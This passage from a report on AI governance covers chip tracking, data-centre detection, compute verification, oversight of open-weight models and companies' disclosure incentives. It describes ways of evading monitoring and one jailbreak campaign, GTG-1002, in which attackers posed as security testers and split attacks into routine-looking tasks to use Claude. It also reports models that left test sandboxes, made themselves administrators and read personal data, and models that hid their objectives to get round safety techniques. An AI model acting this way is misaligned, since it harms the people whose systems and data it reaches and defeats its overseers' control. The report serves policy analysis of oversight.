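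The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it later said it would make some foreign cloud companies use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

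Location tracking would help find missing chips, but it would not show what a chip is computing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) notes that it also would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

### What satellite images and electricity records show

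Large AI data centres are easy to recognise in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, which indicates how much power the computers use and roughly how many chips there are. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document stated.

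The method can also go wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. It now expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

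Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI computing power has grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put it at 15% in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI put it at 45%, with a range of 30% to 78%. Epoch AI works largely from public sources, so a government that could demand electricity records should be able to find more. A pending bill would help as a side effect by requiring annual environmental reports from every AI data centre above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

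Smaller sites are much harder to find. The table combines the training arithmetic above with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what reveals a site, assuming each chip draws about one kilowatt.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | A site that is difficult to conceal |
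| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 9½ months | A cooling plant unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9½ months | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

The limit of about 10 MW comes from one open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. An owner who tries to avoid detection may also be able to hide a larger site than the table implies, since Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

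Electricity records have a similar limit. Computers draw a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A cluster of 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

A developer could also split the training among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulated training over ordinary internet connections, using clusters just too small for a proposed treaty to monitor. In the simulation, 101 clusters matched the training compute of GPT-4, and 625 matched that of Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta. With slow connections of 100 megabits per second, reaching 10²⁵ operations cost about three times as much as it would at one site, which a well-funded group could pay. However, the simulation extrapolates from published experiments, and running hundreds of secret sites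 would take many people, any of whom might reveal the project.

The best-known developers announce their data centres, and Elon Musk posts about his, so concealment is mostly not an issue for these sites. Outsiders know less about how the sites are used. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes does not know which company uses the site or how much of it that company uses. Kestrel's data centre would look the same from above whether its chips were training a model in January, running thousands of Kestrel agents in March, or processing customers' questions.

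### Checking what the chips are doing

A cloud provider knows more than a satellite image can show, including who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure the traffic between those chips. In conventional large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Answering users takes much less communication between groups of chips, so the traffic gives the provider a clue to whether the customer is training a model or using one to answer users.

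Traffic between machines is becoming a weaker clue that a model is being trained. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that this kind of training needs fewer exchanges between machines, so from outside it may look more like ordinary use.

Confidential computing further limits what the provider can see. The hardware encrypts and isolates a customer's data even while processing it, so the provider cannot simply read the model or its inputs from memory. Customers have good reason to want this, because it protects their model weights from a dishonest employee at the cloud company. The provider still knows who the customer is and how many chips it has rented. Confidential computing can also help oversight, because the hardware can issue a signed statement of which software it has loaded.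 A developer could show this statement to an authority without handing over the model.

Researchers studying arms-control-style agreements for AI have made the most progress on how to check what chips are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors verify the entries. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run.

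To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations at a site with 100,000 chips, the operator would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-days in a year. Such a site has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and by the arithmetic above, the run would take less than 1% of them. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8%.

Inspectors could verify the register by repeating part of a declared job and comparing the results. Alternatively, the operator could make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow to coordinate training. They consider this approach especially promising, but concede that for most ways of classifying workloads it is not simple to prove that too little unverified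 time remains.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and checks built into the chips would together be enough at sites an authority already knows about. They are confident partly because the power could be cut as a last resort if doubts remained. They did not assess the legal and commercial obstacles, which look formidable for a company whose research is its main asset. It is also unclear whether measurements from outside the chip can cover every older chip model that lacks built-in security.

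Most of this work is about detecting large training runs. After January, an authority would mainly want to know what Kestrel's agents are doing at run time. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling run-time use, and found that 15 rely on technology that a major provider already has in production. The methods themselves are less advanced than this suggests, because the top rating means only that the underlying technology exists. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

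Ansari also considered how people might defeat these mechanisms, and concluded that they are ready for use only if whoever runs the model cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running its own system, as on a classified government network. A private developer has fewer resources than a state, but it builds, runs and uses the model inside its own data centre, so there is no separate provider or customer to notice if it tampers with the checks.

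## What can anyone see when an organisation runs an open-weight model on its own machines?

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it much as a developer runs an internal model, with no separate provider observing its use. More often, customers send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can see much of how they use the model.

### An attack the developer could watch

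A customer of a hosted model has an account, and every request passes through the developer's computers, which can log it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed customers using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002.

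To look harmless, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked routine individually. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, their software sent several requests per second, faster than any person could work. From such patterns, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

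Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

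Even here the provider's view was limited. Some break-ins had succeeded before Anthropic noticed, and the company says it can see only how people use Claude, so it had no record if the group also used another firm's model. The report contains no logs or technical traces that outsiders could use to check the attribution. Still, this kind of detection has become routine. An index of malware research lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 under the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

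### The same attack on downloaded weights

If the group had used an open-weight model instead, it would not have needed an account with the developer. The website that hosts the weights may record a download, but that record does not necessarily lead to the user. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people can pass copies on and run them on private systems that cannot be monitored.

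Once a group of attackers has the model running, requests and answers travel between machines the group owns, and any logs belong to the group too. It can send thousands of requests at inhuman speed without alerting anyone, and no company can ban its account or withdraw the model.

Victims may still notice an intruder, and investigators can work from the traces it leaves. But each victim sees only its own network, and the traces may not show that a model was involved, let alone which one. Anthropic could see that some 30 targets belonged to one operation. If the attacker had used downloaded weights, someone would have had to work that out by comparing reports from victims who may not have known about each other.

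Many arrangements fall between these two. A group that runs downloaded weights on rented chips is still a cloud company's customer, so a know-your-customer rule could cover it. A customer of a hosted model can also negotiate a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not keep requests and answers after processing them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the innocent example of people who test models on secret questions and may choose zero-retention hosts to keep the questions from leaking.

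A provider with a zero-retention contract could still check each request as it arrives. But it would have trouble detecting a campaign like GTG-1002, because the separate tasks looked legitimate and Anthropic needed days of activity to map the whole campaign.

| Arrangement | Who outside can identify the user? | Who outside has the requests and answers? | Who outside can cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
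| Developer's servers, with logs | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's servers, zero retention | The developer | Nobody, after processing | The developer |
| Downloaded weights, rented chips | The cloud company | Normally nobody | The cloud company |
| Downloaded weights, own machines | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

### How much hardware it takes

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the memory of the chips it runs on. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server has eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in all. It is 44 centimetres high and draws 14.5 kilowatts.

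Even one of the largest open-weight models fits on a machine of this class. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.78 trillion weights, but most of them take about half a byte each, so the model takes up 1.56 terabytes. In July 2026, the chipmaker AMD (2026) loaded it onto a single eight-chip machine and ran it on 1,319 school mathematics problems. AMD estimates that the weights and one very long document would fill about 71% of each chip's memory.

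AMD made no claims about speed, and one server would probably be too slow for a large company. According to Northflank, which sells hosting, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use. Older chips also have less memory, and the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* calls for 16 of them to run an earlier Moonshot model at one byte per weight.

But even 64 chips are only eight servers, which would draw about 116 kilowatts. An organisation would need almost 700 DGX B300 servers to reach the 10 megawatts or so at which satellite images become useful. It would need roughly 1,400, at Nvidia's stated 8-bit speed, to reach the reporting threshold that American officials proposed in 2024. Chip tracking could in principle follow each server to its buyer, but a register of such small purchases would include many ordinary businesses.

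Training thresholds don't help either, because the developer did the training and the user only downloads the result. Monitoring compute can therefore help an authority find the company that trains an open-weight model, but is unlikely to help it find the organisations that run one.

### How long a capability stays on watched servers

The most capable models are still closed, so a user who wants to avoid being watched has to accept a weaker one. A new capability is available only through a provider for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

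Epoch AI measured this delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. The LessWrong analysis estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says that Epoch AI and the US government's CAISI test models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that models are trained to use.

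For cyber attacks, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from the previous November. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer tests of that kind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap is growing again.

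A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

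So after a closed model reaches the market, providers have perhaps half a year to watch how people use its new abilities. That estimate is based on past models, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skill that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

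### Why organisations keep models in-house, and what their staff do anyway

Most reasons for self-hosting have nothing to do with evading the authorities. AISI lists several: no data goes back to the model's developer, the user can adapt the model to a particular task, and nobody else can change or discontinue it. Keeping data in-house matters most to people with a legal duty of secrecy. A law firm that sends client files to a hosted model creates a copy outside its control, as does a hospital that sends patient records. A bank may care just as much that the model it has tested doesn't change.

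Open-weight models can also be cheap. At the developers' list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An organisation that buys its own server pays for hardware and electricity instead, so the saving depends on how much it uses the server.

Governments and companies outside the United States and China have another reason to run open-weight models on their own machines, often called sovereignty. They don't want another country to be able to switch off a system they rely on, and nobody can revoke access to weights already on their own disks. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models gave them a good argument for this approach.

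An organisation may not know about all the AI in its own offices, because employees sometimes use models without permission, which security specialists call shadow AI. When they paste work into a hosted chatbot through a personal account, the developer may have a record even though the employer has none. If they run a small open-weight model on a laptop, neither has a record. An authority that asks a company which models it uses may therefore get an honest but incomplete answer. Surveys measure unauthorised use poorly, because they ask people to admit to something their employer may have forbidden.

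### The EU's rules on open weights and on those who modify them

The AI Act treats publication of a model's weights as a partial substitute for paperwork. Article 53(2) exempts the provider of an open-source model from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from informing companies that build on the model. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

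The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Under Recital 104, being open is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the rules. Deciding which models those are is difficult, because an open-weight model can come close to a recent frontier model in capability and still fall below the Act's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a little over half the threshold. The model scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute.

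A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for eight weeks at a realistic speed. Adapting a model to a firm's own documents normally takes far less compute.

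artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case the company has to meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe this reading as not legally binding, though it will guide enforcement.

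All these duties fall on providers, so an organisation that downloads a model and runs it unchanged does not have to tell the AI Office. One that modifies a model heavily but keeps the result in-house could argue, as Kestrel's developer might, that it has put nothing on the market.

### What openness shows and what it hides

Anyone with a suitable server can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, so its capabilities aren't hidden from outsiders as Kestrel's are. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to the weights. But neither institute can tell from the weights who is running GLM-5.2 today, or for what purpose.

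The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives two views on whether this is a good trade. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can then fend off millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week.

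The disagreement is about who can act first, and one experiment supports Papadatos for at least one kind of flaw. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders can run the same model at the same price, but a fix protects users only after they have installed it.

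Nobody can recall published weights, so an authority's best opportunity to act on what a model can do comes before publication. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models at that stage but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful cyber capabilities from malicious actors.

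## Why would a company keep quiet about what its AI systems can do?

The most capable models are closed, so early news of a dangerous capability usually has to come from the company that developed it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when sellers reveal what they know about their own products. They first found that, under ideal conditions, almost no seller gains by staying silent. AI companies work far from those conditions, and the theory helps show which differences matter.

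### Why silence should not last

Sanford Grossman derived the result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose many firms each sell one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers can't see quality, so they pay a price equal to the average quality they expect.

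If every firm kept quiet, buyers would pay 0.5. A firm with a quality of 0.8 would then do better by publishing its proof, as would every other firm above 0.5. Once those firms have published, buyers know that the silent firms' quality is between 0 and 0.5, and pay them only 0.25. Now every firm above 0.25 gains by publishing, and the price paid to those still silent falls to 0.125. This continues until all but the worst have disclosed, and buyers rightly assume the worst of any firm that is still silent. Economists call this unravelling.

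Unravelling requires buyers to know that the firm has the information and to draw the right conclusion from its silence. The firm must also be able to prove what it knows at no cost, with proof that cannot be faked. If any of these conditions fails, some firms can profitably stay silent.

### What makes silence pay

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of disclosure, c, such as the harm a firm suffers when competitors use what it publishes. Let t be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. That firm gets t − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets t/2, because silent firms have qualities between 0 and t and buyers pay them the average. The two are equal when t = 2c, so firms with quality below 2c stay silent.

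If disclosure costs c = 0.2, the 40% of firms with quality below 0.4 stay silent. A firm with a quality of 0.3 would keep only 0.1 if it disclosed, but gets 0.2 by saying nothing. If c is 0.5 or more, no firm discloses. Buyers in this model pay silent firms what those firms are worth on average, so they aren't fooled, but they can't tell a firm with a quality of 0.05 from one with a quality of 0.35.

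Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, made disclosure free again but let some firms be ignorant of their own quality, with no way to prove it. Take 200 firms, of which 100 don't know their quality. Those 100 are silent and have an average quality of 0.5. Of the 100 that do know, the ones below some level t also stay silent. There are 100t of them, with an average quality of t/2. Buyers can't separate the two groups, so they pay every silent firm the overall average:

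(100 × 0.5 + 100t × t/2) / (100 + 100t) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

At the point of indifference, this price equals t, so t² + 2t − 1 = 0 and t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. An informed firm below 0.41 therefore stays silent. About 141 of the 200 firms say nothing, but only 41 of them are hiding anything. Even the worst firm gets 0.41, because buyers think it may be uninformed.

The two effects reinforce each other. If half of the firms may not know their quality and disclosure also costs 0.2, the threshold by the same calculation is about 0.63.

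### Testing less in order to know less

Dye takes a firm's ignorance as given, but a firm can also choose not to gather information. Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) studies how a duty to disclose affects that choice.

In Dye's example, buyers pay 0.41 to a firm that hasn't tested its product. If the firm tests and may keep quiet about a bad result, it still gets 0.41 after a bad result, but after a good one it gets a price equal to the product's true quality. That averages about 0.59, so the firm gains about 0.17 by testing. If the law instead makes firms disclose whatever they find, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they pay it 0.5. A firm that tests also gets 0.5 on average, minus the price of the test, so it has no reason to test.

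Shavell did not conclude that such duties are a mistake. When buyers can use the information, they pay more for it, so the seller still has a reason to look. For example, a house buyer who knows the basement leaks will store books upstairs. Shavell found that without a duty to disclose, sellers may spend too much on looking, because they can hide any bad news they find.

Developers have less commercial reason to run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, than other tests, because many of the people they protect are not customers. A hospital that hackers might use the model to attack, for example, doesn't pay the developer to check for that risk. If a law requires companies to report their findings but doesn't require them to test, they may test less, and the authority could end up knowing less than before.

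This prediction comes from a model, and AI companies have other reasons to test, since they need to know which safeguards to build. A company is more likely to run weak tests than none. Evaluators who give an AI system few tools and little time may get a reassuring result, which the company can truthfully report.

### Where the comparison with products fails

In the theory, everyone agrees on what good news is. A single finding about an AI model can be good news for one audience and bad news for another, as with the imaginary model Kestrel:

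| Finding about Kestrel | Customers and investors | Regulators | Attackers and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes excellent code | A reason to buy | Little concern by itself | A standard to match |
| It finds unknown flaws in software | Useful for defence | A possible reason to restrict it | A reason to steal the weights |
| An agent left its sandbox | A reason to hesitate | A reason to investigate | A hint about weak controls |

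Buyers also punish silence automatically by paying less, but an official who assumes the worst needs legal grounds to act, and companies can often lawfully stay silent about their internal models. Buyers don't draw any conclusion from silence about a model they have never heard of, so Kestrel's developer loses nothing by keeping quiet.

A company can show that a model solves a problem by letting outsiders watch, but it can hardly prove that a model is unable to do something, because better tools or more computing power might change the result. Anthropic concedes some of this in the prospectus for its share offering. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company's models have become better at getting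 around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline". The more believable such ignorance becomes, the easier it is for a company that knows what its models can do to pretend it doesn't.

### What a company can lose by talking

The clearest risk of disclosure is losing a research lead. OpenAI left the model's size, training compute and data out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Companies have even more to protect now that models help to build their successors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core plan is to use its AI to improve its AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if this fails. A company that published how well its internal model does this work would show competitors that the approach works and how far behind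 they are.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount, which is why the best firms disclose. If the cost rises steeply enough with quality, the best firms withhold information too. An authority therefore can't assume that the companies disclosing the least have the least to report.

Liability is a second motive. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they *knowingly* built models capable of catastrophic harm. A written finding that a model has a dangerous capability helps to show what the developer knew, so a cautious lawyer may want fewer such findings. Staying quiet is also legally risky, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and a warning looks worse if the company hid it. A safe harbour, which limits how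 others can use a company's reports against it, would make reporting less risky.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may not be able to insure itself adequately. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company says that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Insurers normally ask about hazards before they set a price, so a company that cannot buy cover has one less reason to explain its risks to an outsider.

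Companies rarely write down that they are avoiding regulators, but Google's staff once did, in a case involving a software bug rather than an AI capability. In March 2018 they found a flaw in the social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data to outside developers. An internal memo warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators. Google said nothing in public until the *Wall Street Journal* reported the flaw that October.

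AI companies have recent reasons for the same fear. Anthropic had to switch off its Mythos and Fable models worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026, according to Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas*. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Whether or not Anthropic's own statements about the models contributed to the order, other developers could see that they too might have to withdraw a model if its capabilities alarmed officials.

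One company's failure can also hurt the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. A company that discloses a failure early may therefore anger its rivals as well as its customers.

A company's reputation can suffer even when it thinks it is in the right. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and went to court after the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that the company warned the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases. Anthropic also regards its public positions on AI safety as a business risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic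 εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* lists consequences the company considers possible, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in public procurement and visa decisions that affect its staff.

A share offering temporarily gives a company more reason to keep quiet. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June 2026 and announced this in two short paragraphs that gave no price or number of shares. American law allows only bare notices of this kind before the public filing, because regulators may treat promotional statements as an illegal early sale. The public first saw the prospectus on 26 October, almost five months after the SEC received the draft.

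Anthropic's offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Moran puts the company's value after the first day of trading at around $2 trillion, so a disclosure that lowered it by 1% would have cost shareholders about $20 billion. That gave Anthropic a strong motive to time its disclosures carefully, but no public evidence shows that it held back bad news for this reason. In August, between the draft and the public filing, it published the risk report that METR reviewed.

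### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public registers them with the SEC on Form S-1, which includes a section on risk factors. Anthropic's section runs from page 26 to page 119. Xataka counted 48 pages for Uber, 42 for Spotify and 38 for SpaceX.

Some of Anthropic's warnings are specific. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic adds that people have already got around its safeguards. It also describes tests in which an error left four models connected to the internet. The models entered other organisations' systems without permission, in sessions of up to 34 hours. One used a password it had found to make itself an administrator,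 then read somebody's personal data.

Other passages concern internal deployment. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. If those models misbehave, they could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models. CBS News reports that the company expects such inherited flaws to be hard to detect, and that new models may arrive too fast for it to evaluate them properly. In effect, Anthropic is telling investors that it could become unable to monitor what happens on its own computers.

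Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic was about its risks. Xataka points out that a company is harder to sue over a risk it has put in writing, so it has reason to list as many as possible. Candour can also attract customers, since Anthropic says many choose it for its attention to safety. thezvi argues that Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning the risk to human survival only briefly, treating the problem of keeping models under control as fairly ordinary, and trying to sound like a normal business. Both views can be right, because a company can list many risks and still describe them mildly.

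Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is really about the prospectus as a type of document, because securities law requires a company to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares. A danger to a nearby hospital belongs in the prospectus if it might lead to lawsuits or new rules, so Anthropic presents even catastrophe as a risk to its business.

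Officials do not vouch for the contents of a prospectus either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. SEC staff can ask a company for a clearer explanation, but they don't test its models.

The warnings did little visible damage to the sale. Moran reports that Anthropic had projected a price of $70 to $78 a share and sold at $83, and that trading opened at $111.50. Investors may have already known about the risks, or they may only skim such lists. A company in Anthropic's position can apparently admit to serious dangers in general terms and still sell its shares.

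### What a company can gain by talking

AI companies sell capability, so they have good reason to announce it, sometimes early. OpenAI publicised its mathematics result in 2025 while the model was still months from release. Safety can be a selling point too, and Boston 25 News describes how Anthropic uses it to attract business customers.

Companies also compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom want to publish. Apple was known for secrecy until December 2016, when its new head of AI research announced that its scientists could publish their work. Observers widely linked the change to recruiting. Recruiting matters a great deal to a company like Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and, by thezvi's count, more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee.

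Companies bidding for government contracts have good reason to demonstrate their best systems to the officials buying them. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But the officials who buy these systems may have no duty to inform the officials responsible for safety.

A company that wants regulation has to persuade people that its technology is dangerous. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the whole industry to slow down. According to Boston 25 News, he also warned that month that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. Critics of such warnings suspect that established companies want rules that newcomers can't afford. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't make the warnings false, and an authority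 learns something from them whatever the motive. However, the authority gets a forecast without the test results needed to check it.

Securities law adds a legal incentive. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement that contains a material untruth or omits a material fact that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

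Companies can legally stay silent about more once their shares are trading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under a central provision of the main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over a half-truth. Shareholders had already sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, over such a half-truth. After staff found the Google+ flaw, Alphabet told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court let important parts of the case proceed in 2021, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million. These cases give a careful company reason never to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, and to consider saying nothing where no rule requires a statement.

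### Good scores and missing failures

These incentives explain why the same company may publicise its benchmark scores and say little about its failures. Customers compare products using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Outsiders can run many of these on a released model, so a company gains little by hiding a poor score and a lot by announcing a good one first. But when an agent deletes the wrong files during internal use, only the staff know, so the company can keep it quiet.

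A company can mislead readers by publishing only its best results, even if every number is true. Suppose it runs ten tests on which its model is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, then publishes the top three scores. On average, those will be about 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73, with a mean of 0.82, while the mean of all ten is 0.5. A reader who knows there were ten tests can correct for this, but one who doesn't, like Dye's buyers, can't tell a withheld result from a test that was never run.

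Selective publication has been measured in medicine. Erick Turner and colleagues' *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008) compared 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration to what journals published. The agency considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Turner and colleagues could discover this only because the agency had a list of the studies companies had started.

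A company can also have honest reasons not to disclose a failure. A benchmark produces a score within hours, but an engineer may need weeks to find out whether a strange event came from a fault in the model, a badly written instruction or a mistake in the test. If the company describes the event in detail before fixing the cause, it may show others how to repeat it.

### The security case for secrecy

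When a company announces that its model can find serious software flaws, thieves learn that the model's weights are worth stealing, and rival governments learn that the method works. The threat is realistic enough that Anthropic warns investors about it. According to CBS News, the company names state-sponsored hackers, insiders under pressure and people who apply for jobs under false identities.

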